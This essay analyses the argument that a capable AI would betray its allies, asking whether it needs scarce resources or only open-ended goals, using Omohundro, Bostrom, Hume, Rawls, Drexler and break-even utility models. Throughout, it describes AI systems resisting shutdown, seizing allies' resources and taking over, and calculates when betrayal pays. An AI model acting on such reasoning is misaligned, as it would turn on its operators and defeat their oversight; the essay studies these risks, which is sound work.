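# Does the argument that AI would betray its allies need scarce resources, or only unbounded goals?

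## The argument that an AI would betray its allies, and its two premises

The betrayal argument in AI safety holds that a very capable artificial agent will cooperate with its allies for as long as cooperation serves its goal, and will turn on them once taking their resources serves that goal better. The argument doesn't assume that the agent hates anyone, only that it has a goal and the means to pursue it. An ally here is any party, human or AI, with which the agent has been cooperating for mutual benefit. The argument therefore covers an AI system that turns on the company running it, and also several AI systems that join forces and later turn on each other.

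The argument relies heavily on two premises, which writers often state together. The scarcity premise is that the world has too few resources for everyone. The goal premise is that more resources always serve the agent's goal. Either can hold without the other. Six people who each want one glass of water face scarcity if there are only four glasses, even though none of them is greedy. Conversely, a miser always wants more gold, even in a city full of it.

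### Goals, utility and scarcity

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. For example, a student who wants to become a doctor usually wants to pass organic chemistry only as a step toward that. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals find the same means useful, among them survival and resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to driving, where people have many different destinations but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel.

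A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. If utility is the number of paperclips made, an even chance of 100 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 50, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 40.

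The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from the year before, that an AI would become this orderly because disorderly agents lose out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste energy, and other agents can make money from the confusion. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to notice and remove such weaknesses. But his argument relies on the move to a utility function, which *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his reasoning, treats as a key assumption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related point in *The Superintelligent Will*, that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. Still, the betrayal argument probably doesn't require a perfectly orderly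 agent, so long as the agent mostly chooses actions by how well they serve its goal.

Goals differ in whether more resources always help to achieve them. A satiable goal can be completely fulfilled with a finite amount. Someone laying a table for six needs six chairs, and a seventh adds nothing. With an open-ended goal, more resources always help at least a little, as they do for a stamp collector who wants the largest collection possible. Utility plotted against resources therefore keeps rising for an open-ended goal but goes flat at some point for a satiable one.

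A goal can be open-ended even if its utility function is bounded. For example, *U(r) = r/(1 + r)* never reaches 1, however large *r* becomes, but every additional unit still increases it. Going from 99 units to 199 raises utility from 0.99 to 0.995.

Scarcity also comes in two kinds. A resource is absolutely scarce when there is too little to meet the satiable needs of all parties, such as what each needs to survive. In a severe drought, for example, a village reservoir may hold too little drinking water for the villagers. A resource is relatively scarce when the parties would together use more than the available supply if it were free, however large that supply is. In a wet year the same reservoir might hold many times what the village needs for drinking and washing, yet still run low if water were free, because every household would fill a swimming pool. Relative scarcity depends on what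 people want as well as on how much there is, which makes it easy to mistake the two premises for one.

### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument has six steps:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. Staying in existence and holding resources help it to achieve that goal.
3. For a time, allies help it to get more of both than it could get alone, so it cooperates.
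4. The allies themselves hold resources that the agent could use.
5. The agent becomes able to take those resources at low cost and with little risk.
6. Taking them now serves the goal better than further cooperation would, so the agent takes them.

The goal premise enters at step 2 and matters most at step 4. Almost any goal needs some resources, and few people would dispute step 2 if it means only that. Step 4 requires the agent to still have a use for its allies' share in addition to what it already has. Someone with six guests and six chairs, for example, would not meet this condition, because they have no use for the neighbour's chairs.

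The argument uses the scarcity premise to get from step 4 to step 6. Scarcity gives an agent a reason to take what its ally holds instead of collecting unclaimed resources. An agent surrounded by unclaimed energy and matter could still use its ally's share, but it doesn't follow that the agent would fight for it.

Steps 5 and 6 also assume that the agent can win without losing much, and that its final goal gives little or no weight to its allies' welfare or to keeping promises. An agent that cared about its allies for their own sake would count harm to them as a loss. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, focused on the comparison in step 6 and proposed that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on what the agent expects from cooperating, from a successful attack and from a failed one. He also suggested building systems whose demand for resources people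 could easily satisfy, which is in effect a proposal to remove the goal premise. An agent may also attack out of fear that its ally will attack first, rather than out of greed.

### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) gave the resource half of the argument its standard form. Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have several "drives", including drives to protect themselves, to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it, and did not mean an urge or a feeling.

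Omohundro (2008), the published version, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) restates the example in more detail, giving the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutoring, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The utility function doesn't penalize any of these actions.

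"As many games as possible" is an open-ended goal, so the example already includes the goal premise. A robot that wanted to win ten games and then stop would have some of the same reasons for a while, but Omohundro did not work through that case. His general claim, that one can "usually" achieve better outcomes with more resources, is more cautious than the example.

The scarcity premise is less explicit. Omohundro expected systems to prefer getting resources early, both to use them for longer and because the first to arrive can keep others out. Keeping others out only helps if there isn't enough for everyone's purposes. Yet in the same passage he observed that most resources are in space, and expected systems to race for those as well. If others already hold resources, he wrote, systems will be motivated to acquire them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder." The betrayal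 argument is about what would make an agent switch from trade to the other methods.

All of this is reasoning about idealised agents and is not based on experiments. *AI prediction case study 5* separates a weak claim, that AIs could have these drives, from the strong claim that they very likely would, and finds the strong one poorly supported. One reason for doubt is that only some people seek to improve themselves in the way Omohundro described. He cited those people as evidence, but others don't do this, and many reject high-powered careers. Anyone who defends the strong claim has to explain why advanced AIs would differ from these people, or why such people would change if they became superintelligent. The objection has some force against a claim about "almost all systems", but much less against a claim about a system designed to maximise something.

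### Bostrom's convergence thesis

Bostrom generalized the idea into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such value, because even an agent that places no value on its own existence can keep working towards its goal if it survives. Resources are another, because with mature technology an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose.

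Bostrom then rejected as "entirely unwarranted" the idea that a superintelligence with no competitors to impress might be content with a modest amount of resources. He argued mainly that expansion would take very little. By building and launching one probe that can copy itself, an agent could colonise much of the observable universe, so even a tiny benefit would justify doing it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers for planning the planet's affairs, or defences to guard it.

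His most striking case is a goal that looks satiable. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. Each test adds less certainty than the one before. But if testing sacrifices nothing the agent cares about, and no other action has a higher expected utility, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests. So an agent that is never quite certain it has achieved a satiable goal can act as if the goal were open-ended.

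These examples depend heavily on the goal premise and hardly at all on scarcity. Bostrom's expanding agent already has plentiful resources, and it expands because doing so uses little of what it has. It also has no allies. His strongest conclusions concern what he called a singleton, a superintelligence with no significant rivals, in a universe where nobody else has claimed the matter. He was much less sure about cases with other powerful agents. A latecomer may find everything taken, and he admitted that strategic considerations matter in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". This leaves a gap in the betrayal argument, which concerns agents with allies, often of similar strength.

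Bostrom discusses betrayal only at the end of his paper. He imagines an agent whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi and which behaves well because good behaviour currently serves that goal. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn." This is a simple case of step 6. The passage relies only on a goal that has no end and a comparison between two courses of action, with no premise about the size of the universe. A footnote adds that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

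Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares later proved a formal version. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, agents trade only while they gain more from trade than from force.

### A story about coalitions

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote mainly about a single agent facing the rest of the world. A game-theoretic analysis of how AIs might rewrite their own goals opens with a fictional story from 2020 in which the agent has partners of its own kind.

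It begins with an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. Promises would not reassure them, because both sides know the AI would break them once it had nothing to fear. So the AI rewrites its utility function to give real weight to its programmers' wishes, and later to the flourishing of humanity. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

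The AI then spreads through nearby galaxies and meets superintelligences from other civilisations. They form coalitions and fight wars over the universe's resources. Within each coalition, every agent sees that its partners are getting smarter and so will find better ways to betray it. Each therefore uses much of what it gains to work out how to seem trustworthy, whether or not it is. Eventually the AI is one of thousands of peers, and competition pushes all of them to the edge of survival. They give up most of their original goals for whatever helps them survive and win allies. Most also take on a little of each other's concerns so that they can trust one another, and a small regard for paperclips and for people spreads across the universe.

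Scarcity in the story is relative at first and absolute by the end. While the coalitions fight over the universe, each agent already controls galaxies and fights because it could use more. The analysis that follows the story defines the final environment as one where many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive, and where an agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. It also assumes that all the agents have the same technology and do not coordinate to ease the competition. An agent in that environment has a reason to fight even if it only wants to stay alive, whereas an agent that owns several galaxies needs another reason, which in the story is that it wants more paperclips.

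The story is weak evidence for the betrayal argument, since its author can make the agents do anything. It also contains an example against the argument. The AI that could have betrayed humanity doesn't, because earlier it had reason to make itself trustworthy and really did change.

### The premises in one breath

Most versions of the argument do not separate unbounded goals from scarce resources even this much. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would prefer to share the future with as few others as possible, because an undivided universe offers more for any "open-ended preferences that aren't fundamentally satiable". The universe is the resource to be divided, and the preferences make any division a loss. In a footnote, they extend the point to alliances, arguing that superintelligences that had already agreed to split the reachable resources would not want to negotiate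 with newcomers and split them again.

Michael Cohen, who wrote a 2022 paper on advanced artificial agents with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, came closer to separating the two premises. He told the news site Motherboard that with infinite resources he would be "extremely uncertain about what would happen", but that with finite resources there is "unavoidable competition" (quoted in Futurism's *We're Doomed*). Scarcity is only part of his argument. A fuller quotation in Mind Matters' sceptical article *Oh, Not This Again* (2022) includes what he called "the other key part", that the agent would have an "insatiable appetite for more energy".

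He explained why an agent would keep seeking more energy in a thread quoted in IFLScience's *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible*. In his example, an agent gets its reward when a camera registers the number 1. More energy can always raise the probability that the camera will register that number forever, but people need some energy to grow food. The agent's utility is bounded, since no probability exceeds 1, but its goal is open-ended. The human need for energy in the example can be fully met. Whether the agent and people must come into conflict depends on how much energy there is, how easily the agent can reach the unused part, and whether it would leave people what they need if the rest were vast.

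Cohen compared finite resources with infinite ones. His remark does not settle the case where resources are finite but could meet every ally's needs many times over. The evidence has to show whether an agent with an unbounded goal would still gain by turning on its allies when resources are that plentiful, and whether an agent with a goal that can be fully met would have any reason to do so before resources ran short.

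## Four combinations of goals and resources

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked whether abundant resources would end rivalry between people. He was trying to explain why societies have rules of property and justice.

### Hume and Rawls on the circumstances of justice

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that these rules exist because people's generosity is limited and nature provides less than they want. If either fact changed enough, the rules would have no use. People who cared about strangers as much as about themselves would not need to mark off what was theirs, and Hume thought that close friends and married couples already come near to this. People who had enough of everything would not need to either, just as nobody owns the air, although hardly anything is more valuable.

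Hume later added the opposite extreme, severe scarcity, in *Of Justice*. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will save them, no matter who owned it before, and the starving inhabitants of a besieged city will take other people's food rather than die. Rules of property therefore belong between the two extremes, where people have less than they want but enough to benefit from cooperating. One resource can fall in this middle range while another does not. In a dry country with few inhabitants, people may own water but not land.

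Hume's limited generosity corresponds to the assumption that the agent gives little weight to its allies' welfare, not to the goal premise. That premise appears elsewhere in the *Treatise*, where Hume calls the desire to acquire possessions for ourselves and our friends "insatiable".

He also noticed that rivalry requires something worth taking. Nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and an attacker who injures someone gains none of the health the victim loses. But possessions can change hands without losing their value. By the same reasoning, an AI that turned on its ally might gain the ally's fuel and computers but lose the ally's skills and goodwill.

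In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls called these background conditions the circumstances of justice. People share an interest in cooperating, since it gives all of them a better life than they could have alone. But their interests also conflict, because each prefers a larger share of what they produce together. Rawls kept Hume's condition of moderate scarcity and added that nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest, but he put less weight on selfishness. In his account, people conflict because they have different plans of life, which may be entirely unselfish. Even two saints can have ideals that are hard to reconcile. This version suits the betrayal argument better than Hume's, because an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips isn't selfish in the ordinary sense.

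Rawls also made an assumption that closely resembles instrumental convergence. He imagined people who do not know their own aims, and supposed that they would want more rather than less of any general-purpose means, such as liberties and opportunities. He granted that some of them might later find, for religious or other reasons, that they did not want more, but replied that nobody would force them to accept it. His reply shows that extra resources do no harm to someone who can leave them unused, but it does not show that such a person has a reason to take a neighbour's.

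### Scarcity depends on demand

Hume described goods as scarce "in comparison of the wants and desires of men". Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) builds its definition of economics on the same idea. Bad eggs are rarer than good eggs, but only good eggs are scarce, because people want more of them than there are and nobody wants bad ones. A community of ascetics might have more of some goods than it could use, while a community of pleasure-seekers with the same goods would be poor.

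Robbins's best example is the armistice of 11 November 1918. Britain's guns and munitions factories were wealth at five to eleven that morning but a burden ten minutes later, because demand for them had collapsed even though the guns themselves had not changed.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) translates this way of thinking into formal logic. Under its axiom of scarcity, at some moment some actor has two different actions available that use the same thing. The axiom specifies competing uses but no quantity, so a large stock can satisfy it as easily as a small one.

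A little arithmetic shows what this does to the two premises. Suppose that two parties share a stock *S*. The first can use an amount *a* before more stops helping, and the second can use an amount *b*. Their interests in the stock conflict if no division gives both of them all they can use, which happens when

*a + b > S*.

If both goals are satiable, *a* and *b* are finite, and a large enough stock removes the conflict. If the first party's goal is open-ended, more always helps, so any finite stock is relatively scarce as long as someone else also has a use for it.

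An open-ended goal and a finite universe together imply relative scarcity, so the premises are not independent. Absolute scarcity is a further claim. Economists have also blurred the distinction between unlimited wants and scarcity. Econlib's *Stationary Conditions*, for example, attributes the need to economise to both unlimited wants and scarce natural goods, but if wants are unlimited, any finite supply of those goods is scarce.

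The same point limits what Hume's thought experiment can establish. He imagined a world so rich that everyone has whatever their "most voracious appetites" could want. There can be enough air for everyone because a person can breathe only so much of it. But if the desire for possessions is insatiable, as he also believed, no finite world could be rich enough to satisfy it.

Whether anyone has such a desire is a separate question. Robbins thought that people normally want money for what it will buy, and that only a miser, a "psychological monstrosity", wants to pile it up without end. Resources can be useful to an agent whose goal is not open-ended, so an open-ended goal is a further assumption about the agent. An AI built to maximise a quantity with no upper limit would be like the miser, but many other possible AIs would not.

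### The four cases

In the table below, "too little" and "plenty" refer to absolute scarcity, because an open-ended goal already creates relative scarcity. Resources are plentiful if there is enough for every party to survive and fulfil any satiable goals it has.

| Goals | Stock | Example | Do interests in the stock conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Too little | Two survivors on a raft have one ration, and each needs a whole ration to live until rescue | Yes |
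| Satiable | Plenty | The same survivors have ten rations | No |
| Open-ended | Too little | Two automated factories each need 10 megawatts to keep running, and their power station supplies 15 | Yes, over survival and over output |
| Open-ended | Plenty | Two factory-builders divide 1,000 galaxies | Yes, over output |

Each survivor on the raft needs only one ration, but their interests conflict because they need two in total (*a + b* = 2) and have only one (*S* = 1). Rivalry therefore doesn't require an open-ended goal. If the survivors catch a fish that is as good as a ration, the rivalry ends, because neither has any further reason to want what the other holds.

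The shortage would remain even if everyone were kind. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, repeats the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's example of perfectly selfless shipwreck survivors. Each is tempted to leave the food to the others, but if they all did so, they would all starve. They need a rule for dividing the food as much as selfish people do, although none of them is likely to steal it.

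With ten rations, the conflict disappears if the survivors know when rescue will come. Each survivor takes one, which leaves eight, and neither would gain by robbing the other. But if rescue might take a day or a month, each could use more rations as insurance, and ten may not be plenty. Hume allowed for this by stipulating that his world of abundance was free from "any uncertainty in the event". Uncertainty causes a similar problem for Bostrom's agent, which keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

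An agent's goal of survival can be satiable, such as staying alive until Friday. It can also be open-ended, such as maximizing the chance of surviving forever, if more resources can always raise that chance a little. An argument can therefore start from a modest wish to survive and conclude that the agent wants unlimited resources, without stating the premise that its goal is open-ended.

The two factories have both kinds of reason to compete. Each needs 10 megawatts to keep running and turns any extra power into more goods. At 15 megawatts, only one can stay on. At 20 or even 200 megawatts, both can, but either would still produce more with some of the other's power. People who imagine AIs fighting over resources often have something like the 15-megawatt case in mind. That case is a poor test of the argument because both premises hold, and the factories would still be in conflict if only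 one were removed.

Rivalry doesn't require absolute scarcity. Suppose two factory-builders each have 500 galaxies, with everything they need to survive, and want to build as many factories as possible. Either could build more with 501 galaxies, so each would prefer a larger share. Giving them 2,000 galaxies wouldn't change this.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents an economic model with the same structure. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, with a share *x* going to humans and 1 − *x* to the AI. The AI's capability is how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources. Whether the unit stands for a farm or 1,000 galaxies, a larger *x* leaves less for the AI. The model assumes an open-ended goal and a fixed stock of resources, so it isn't evidence that AIs will have such goals.

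Many real pairs would be mixed, with one party's goal satiable and the other's open-ended. For example, a family that needs a single field to feed itself might live next to a machine whose goal is to acquire as much land as possible. They are in conflict even though only the machine has a motive to take the other's land, and the family's contentment with its one field doesn't protect it.

When both parties can use a finite stock, absolute scarcity is enough to put their interests in conflict, and so is an open-ended goal on either side. Either condition can create the conflict without the other. If neither holds, the parties have no conflict over how much each gets.

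But parties whose interests conflict may still avoid a fight. The survivors could draw lots. The builders could keep to their 500 galaxies each, because a war might destroy more than the winner would gain. A builder's temptation to take one more galaxy depends on how quickly additional resources lose their value to it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* accordingly has separate terms for what each side would lose if bargaining failed. Hume went further and argued that the insatiable desire for possessions restrains itself, because people who think for a moment see that they will acquire far more by keeping the peace than by plundering one another.

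His argument relies on the parties needing each other, or at least being able to hurt each other. Hume also imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment. He thought that humans should treat them gently but would not be bound by justice towards them, and that the creatures would keep their possessions only with humans' permission. A group of humans facing a far more capable AI might be in the creatures' position, and self-interest would then give the AI much less reason for restraint.

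### Incompatible wishes about one thing

The four cases concern how much each party gets. But parties can also disagree about what should happen to one particular thing, and then extra resources may not help. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not Michael Cohen, the AI researcher) raised this objection to Rawls. He argued that people in a world of plenty could still be spiteful, and that their ideals could require them to do different things with the same resources.

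Tebble develops the objection with an imaginary land of abundance called Cornucopia. One group there has a duty to build a certain place of worship. A second group has a duty to build a different one and to make sure the first does not exist. A third objects to all places of worship. Cornucopia has enough stone for every building anyone could want, but nobody can satisfy all three groups.

Tebble concludes that scarcity plays no part in explaining why people need justice. This would go too far as a claim about rivalry over resources, because if two groups are in dispute only because they lack stone, more stone ends the dispute. But the example does show another source of conflict that neither premise covers.

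How much abundance helps depends on what the parties want. Suppose an astronomer wants a dark, quiet moon for a telescope and a mining company wants a moon to dig up. If any moon will do, a second moon resolves the conflict. If both want the same moon, more moons help only if the company accepts some of them as compensation. And if the astronomer wants every moon left untouched, each new moon adds to the conflict. That goal could still be satiable, since leaving all the moons alone would fulfil it completely.

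According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), power is also plausibly at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, because one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others are unable to stop it. If so, an agent that seeks power will also try, to some extent, to disempower others. This gives it a motive to turn on an ally even if it doesn't want the ally's resources. The motive is strongest when the agent's goal concerns the whole world and weakest when the agent cares only about its own part of it.

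### Infinite resources

With an infinite stock, it is no longer clear what "more" means. Suppose the units are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one agent has the odd-numbered units while its ally has the even-numbered ones. Each has infinitely many. If the first agent then takes its ally's units as well, it holds everything, but by the usual mathematical way of comparing infinite collections it has no more units than before. Its original units can be paired one by one with the whole stock: 1 with 1, 3 with 2, 5 with 3, and so on.

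In another sense it does have more, because it has every unit it started with and others besides. Whether an agent with an unbounded goal gains therefore depends on how that goal ranks infinite amounts. An agent that cares only about the total number of paperclips could make infinitely many from the odd units alone, so it has nothing to gain from the even ones. An agent that prefers any outcome that adds paperclips in some places and removes them from none would still want its ally's share.

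Expected utility doesn't help much either. If utility is the number of paperclips, a one per cent chance of infinitely many has the same infinite expected value as a certainty of infinitely many, so expected utility doesn't rank a safe plan above a reckless one. A bounded function of resources *r*, such as *r/(1 + r)*, avoids this problem, and it is natural to say that an agent with infinite resources has reached its maximum utility and has no reason to betray anyone for more. Michael Cohen's uncertainty about what an AI would do with infinite resources seems reasonable, since the answer depends on details of the goal that the betrayal argument usually omits.

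Rivalry returns if the agents can only use the infinite stock at a limited rate. Two villages beside an endless lake will still compete for water if they share a single pump, because the pump limits how much they can draw at once. Real agents would face limits of this kind, if only because nothing can travel faster than light.

Suppose two allied agents each have machines that collect 10 units of resources a year. After *t* years each has collected 10*t* units, but an agent that seized its ally's machines intact at the start would have 20*t*. Both totals grow without limit, but the agent that betrayed its ally is always ahead. An agent therefore has a motive to betray its ally if it cares about when it gets results, or if it might not survive to collect everything later.

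The motive to betray an ally is weaker if the machines can build more of themselves. If each agent's stock of machines doubles every ten years, an agent that seizes an equally large stock from an ally gets only what it could have had by waiting ten years. A patient agent might not think that worth a war, but an agent that cared about being ahead at every date would.

Time is limited for most agents, even when nothing else is. Ludwig von Mises observed in *Human Action* (1949) that people would have to economise time even in Cockaigne, the mythical land of plenty, unless they were immortal and forever young and healthy. Even an AI that does not age would have to put some things off under the axioms of Komendarczyk and colleagues, which allow each actor only one action at any moment, however long it lives. They include the scarcity of time among their theorems. This scarcity becomes a reason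 for rivalry when an ally controls machines, workers or points of access that would let the agent do more at once. It is not a reason by itself, because the agent cannot simply add an ally's time to its own.

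## How a larger stock of resources changes the temptation to betray

With abundant resources, the two factory-builders would still want each other's galaxies, but they may risk less to get them. Someone with one blanket on a freezing night might fight hard for a second, while someone with a thousand may find a use for a thousand more but probably won't risk the first thousand to get them.

### Drexler's argument from expansion

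The engineer Eric Drexler (2018) based an argument for cooperation on this difference in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the transcript of a talk. He expected advanced AI to expand productive capacity enormously, and argued that parties who foresaw a thousandfold expansion would have little to gain from fighting over shares. Drexler (2024) restated the argument in an AI Prospects article with the same title. He was thinking of people, companies and states, but the same arithmetic applies to any two parties.

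Drexler assumed logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Suppose A and B each hold 0.5 units, and the total grows by 50%. An equal split gives A 0.75 units, which raises A's utility by 0.41. If A takes 90% instead, A's utility rises by 0.99, and B drops from 0.5 units to 0.15. A therefore has a lot to gain from taking more than an equal share, and B has good reason to resist.

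Suppose that the total grows a thousandfold. An equal split gives each party 500 units and raises A's utility by about 6.9. If A took 90% instead, its utility would rise by about 7.5, and B would have 100 units, 200 times what B started with.

The gap in value between a 50% share and a 90% share is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, whatever the total. A therefore gains as much from greed after the expansion as before, but that gain shrinks relative to the value of a peaceful share, from more than that value to about a twelfth of it.

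This matters because a grab can fail. If failure leaves A with its original half unit, A should try the grab after a 50% expansion only if the chance of success is above 41%. After a thousandfold expansion, the chance has to be above 92%. Drexler gave no probabilities, but he similarly concluded that greed provokes conflict and that, once A allows for the risk, trying to take everything makes A worse off. If A could take 90% without risk, the extra 0.59 would still be worth having.

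Drexler himself pointed out a problem with log utility. Most people living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling their income than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million, but under log utility both doublings add the same amount. He therefore stressed that his argument is about a single decision covering the whole expansion, as seen from the starting point.

Ten doublings also multiply the total about a thousandfold, but suppose they come one at a time and A loses only the gain from the latest doubling if a grab fails. A then needs only a 54% chance of success to justify a grab at the first doubling. An AI economy that grew quickly but in many steps might therefore offer less protection against betrayal than one that grew in a single enormous leap.

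Drexler also listed motives that abundance doesn't remove. People care about status, which depends on having more than others. He thought great wealth would soften this to some extent, and imagined a future where billionaires build starships while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. He was less optimistic about the desire for power over others. An agent that cares only about its percentage of the total would be equally tempted by the same percentage whether the total was one galaxy or a thousand.

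Security is another concern, because a neighbour with more resources can build more weapons. Drexler's AI Prospects article says good defences could keep a poorer party safe from a richer one, but leaves the case for that claim to further work. His argument depends on the claim, because without such defences, an expansion that makes both parties rich could also give each more reason to fear the other.

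### A break-even model

A simple model shows how much the result depends on the shape of the agent's utility function. An agent and its ally share a stock *R* equally. The agent can keep its half or try to seize everything, which leaves it with *R* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The model ignores the damage from fighting, which would usually make betrayal less attractive.

Let *p* be the agent's chance of success and *U* its utility function, with *U*(0) = 0. Keeping the peace gives it *U*(*R*/2), while betrayal has an expected utility of *p* × *U*(*R*). Betrayal is better if

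*p* > *U*(*R*/2) / *U*(*R*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The higher it is, the surer the agent must be of winning before betrayal is worthwhile.

If utility is linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much, the break-even probability is 0.5 for every *R*. This agent will gamble half a galaxy for a whole one at slightly better than even odds, and will gamble half a billion galaxies for a billion at the same odds. With square-root utility, the break-even probability is about 0.71, again for every *R*. Square-root utility has diminishing returns, since the second half of the stock adds less than the first, but half the stock is worth about 71% of the whole at every size. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not enough to make betrayal less tempting as the stock grows.

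Log utility needs an adjustment because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent would never accept any risk of losing everything. Suppose instead that failure leaves the agent with a subsistence level *r*, and that its utility is ln(*x*/*r*), where *x* is what it holds. The break-even probability is then 0.70 if *R* is 10 times *r*, 0.90 if it is 1,000 times *r*, and 0.95 if it is a million times *r*.

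A stock of about 1,000*r* is ten doublings above subsistence, so the agent's half is nine doublings above it. Betrayal risks those nine doublings to gain one more, so the agent needs a 90% chance of success to break even. At a million times subsistence, it risks about nineteen doublings to gain one. The protection grows slowly with the stock. Raising the break-even probability to 99% would take a hundred doublings, or about 10³⁰ times subsistence.

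Under the same formula, severe scarcity makes an attack worthwhile at any chance of success. If the stock is only 2*r*, the agent's half is no better than what it would have after a failed attack, so it loses nothing by trying.

If the agent's goal is satiable, a large enough stock removes any gain from betrayal. Say *k* units fulfil the goal completely, and smaller amounts fulfil it in proportion. When the stock is *k*, the agent's half meets half of its goal, and the break-even probability is 0.5. This probability rises steadily to 1 as the stock grows to 2*k*. From then on, the agent's own half is enough, and even a guaranteed victory would add nothing. If half the required amount is useless, as half a ration is to the survivors on the raft, the break-even probability is 0 until the stock reaches 2*k*, then jumps to 1 and stays there.

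### Survival as an open-ended goal

In Michael Cohen's camera example, more resources always raise the probability of success a little, though never to 1. Survival can work the same way. Suppose an agent with *x* units survives with probability 1 − *k*/*x*, where *k* is the minimum below which it has no chance. With 10*k* its chance is 90%, and with 100*k* it is 99%. If its half of the stock is 1,000*k*, it survives with probability 0.999 by keeping the peace, and 0.9995 if it takes its ally's half as well. Betrayal therefore improves its chance of survival only if the probability of success is above 0.999/0.9995, which means a risk of failure below about 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

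The table compares the five goals, with *r* and *k* both set to one unit.

| Goal | *R* = 10 | *R* = 1,000 | *R* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square-root utility | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Log utility | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Survival, 1 − *k*/*x* | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Satiable goal that one unit fulfils | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four goals are all open-ended, but with a million units the survival-seeker becomes extremely cautious, while the linear agent remains as ready to gamble as before. Two agents can therefore both have unbounded goals and still behave very differently when resources are plentiful.

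The survival figures depend on how quickly the danger shrinks as resources grow. If the danger were inversely proportional to only the square root of resources, an agent whose half share is 1,000*k* would accept a risk of just under 1%, almost twenty times as much. The calculation also treats the ally as harmless. An agent that saw its ally as the main threat to its survival would have a separate reason to attack.

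### What has to grow along with the stock

In the model, the agent's share grows with the stock. If the share stays the same size while the rest grows, abundance can make betrayal more tempting. If a log-utility agent holds 1,000 times its subsistence level and could seize a total of a million times that level, betrayal breaks even at a 0.5 probability of success. If the total is a billion times subsistence, the break-even probability falls to a third.

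This problem is central for the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, who consider paying a misaligned AI not to rebel. They imagine an AI with linear utility and a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe. Log utility would lower the price, but it has no upper limit, so for any fixed payment there is some prize large enough to tempt the AI. They therefore recommend training AIs to have a utility function with a ceiling that they approach quickly. Their main example, with wealth *w* in dollars, is

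*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

Suppose an AI with this function has a 50% chance of taking over and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay. An offer of about $394 would be enough to make it cooperate, however large the universe is. The AI's goal is still open-ended, because another dollar always adds something, but $394 brings it so close to the function's upper limit that more money would add almost nothing. Even with a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, which makes the AI nearly indifferent to risk over sums of around $1,000, the required offer is about $3.94 million.

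The break-even model assumes that the agent loses nearly everything if betrayal fails, but an agent may have a reserve that its ally can't touch. Suppose that a log-utility agent and its ally share 1,000 units equally. The agent's break-even probability is 0.90 if it has one unit in reserve, 0.58 if it has 1,000, and 0.50 if it has a million. With a million in reserve, the contested units are a tiny part of its wealth, so it gambles almost like an agent with linear utility. A richer world can therefore make this agent more willing to betray if most of the new wealth is safely its own.

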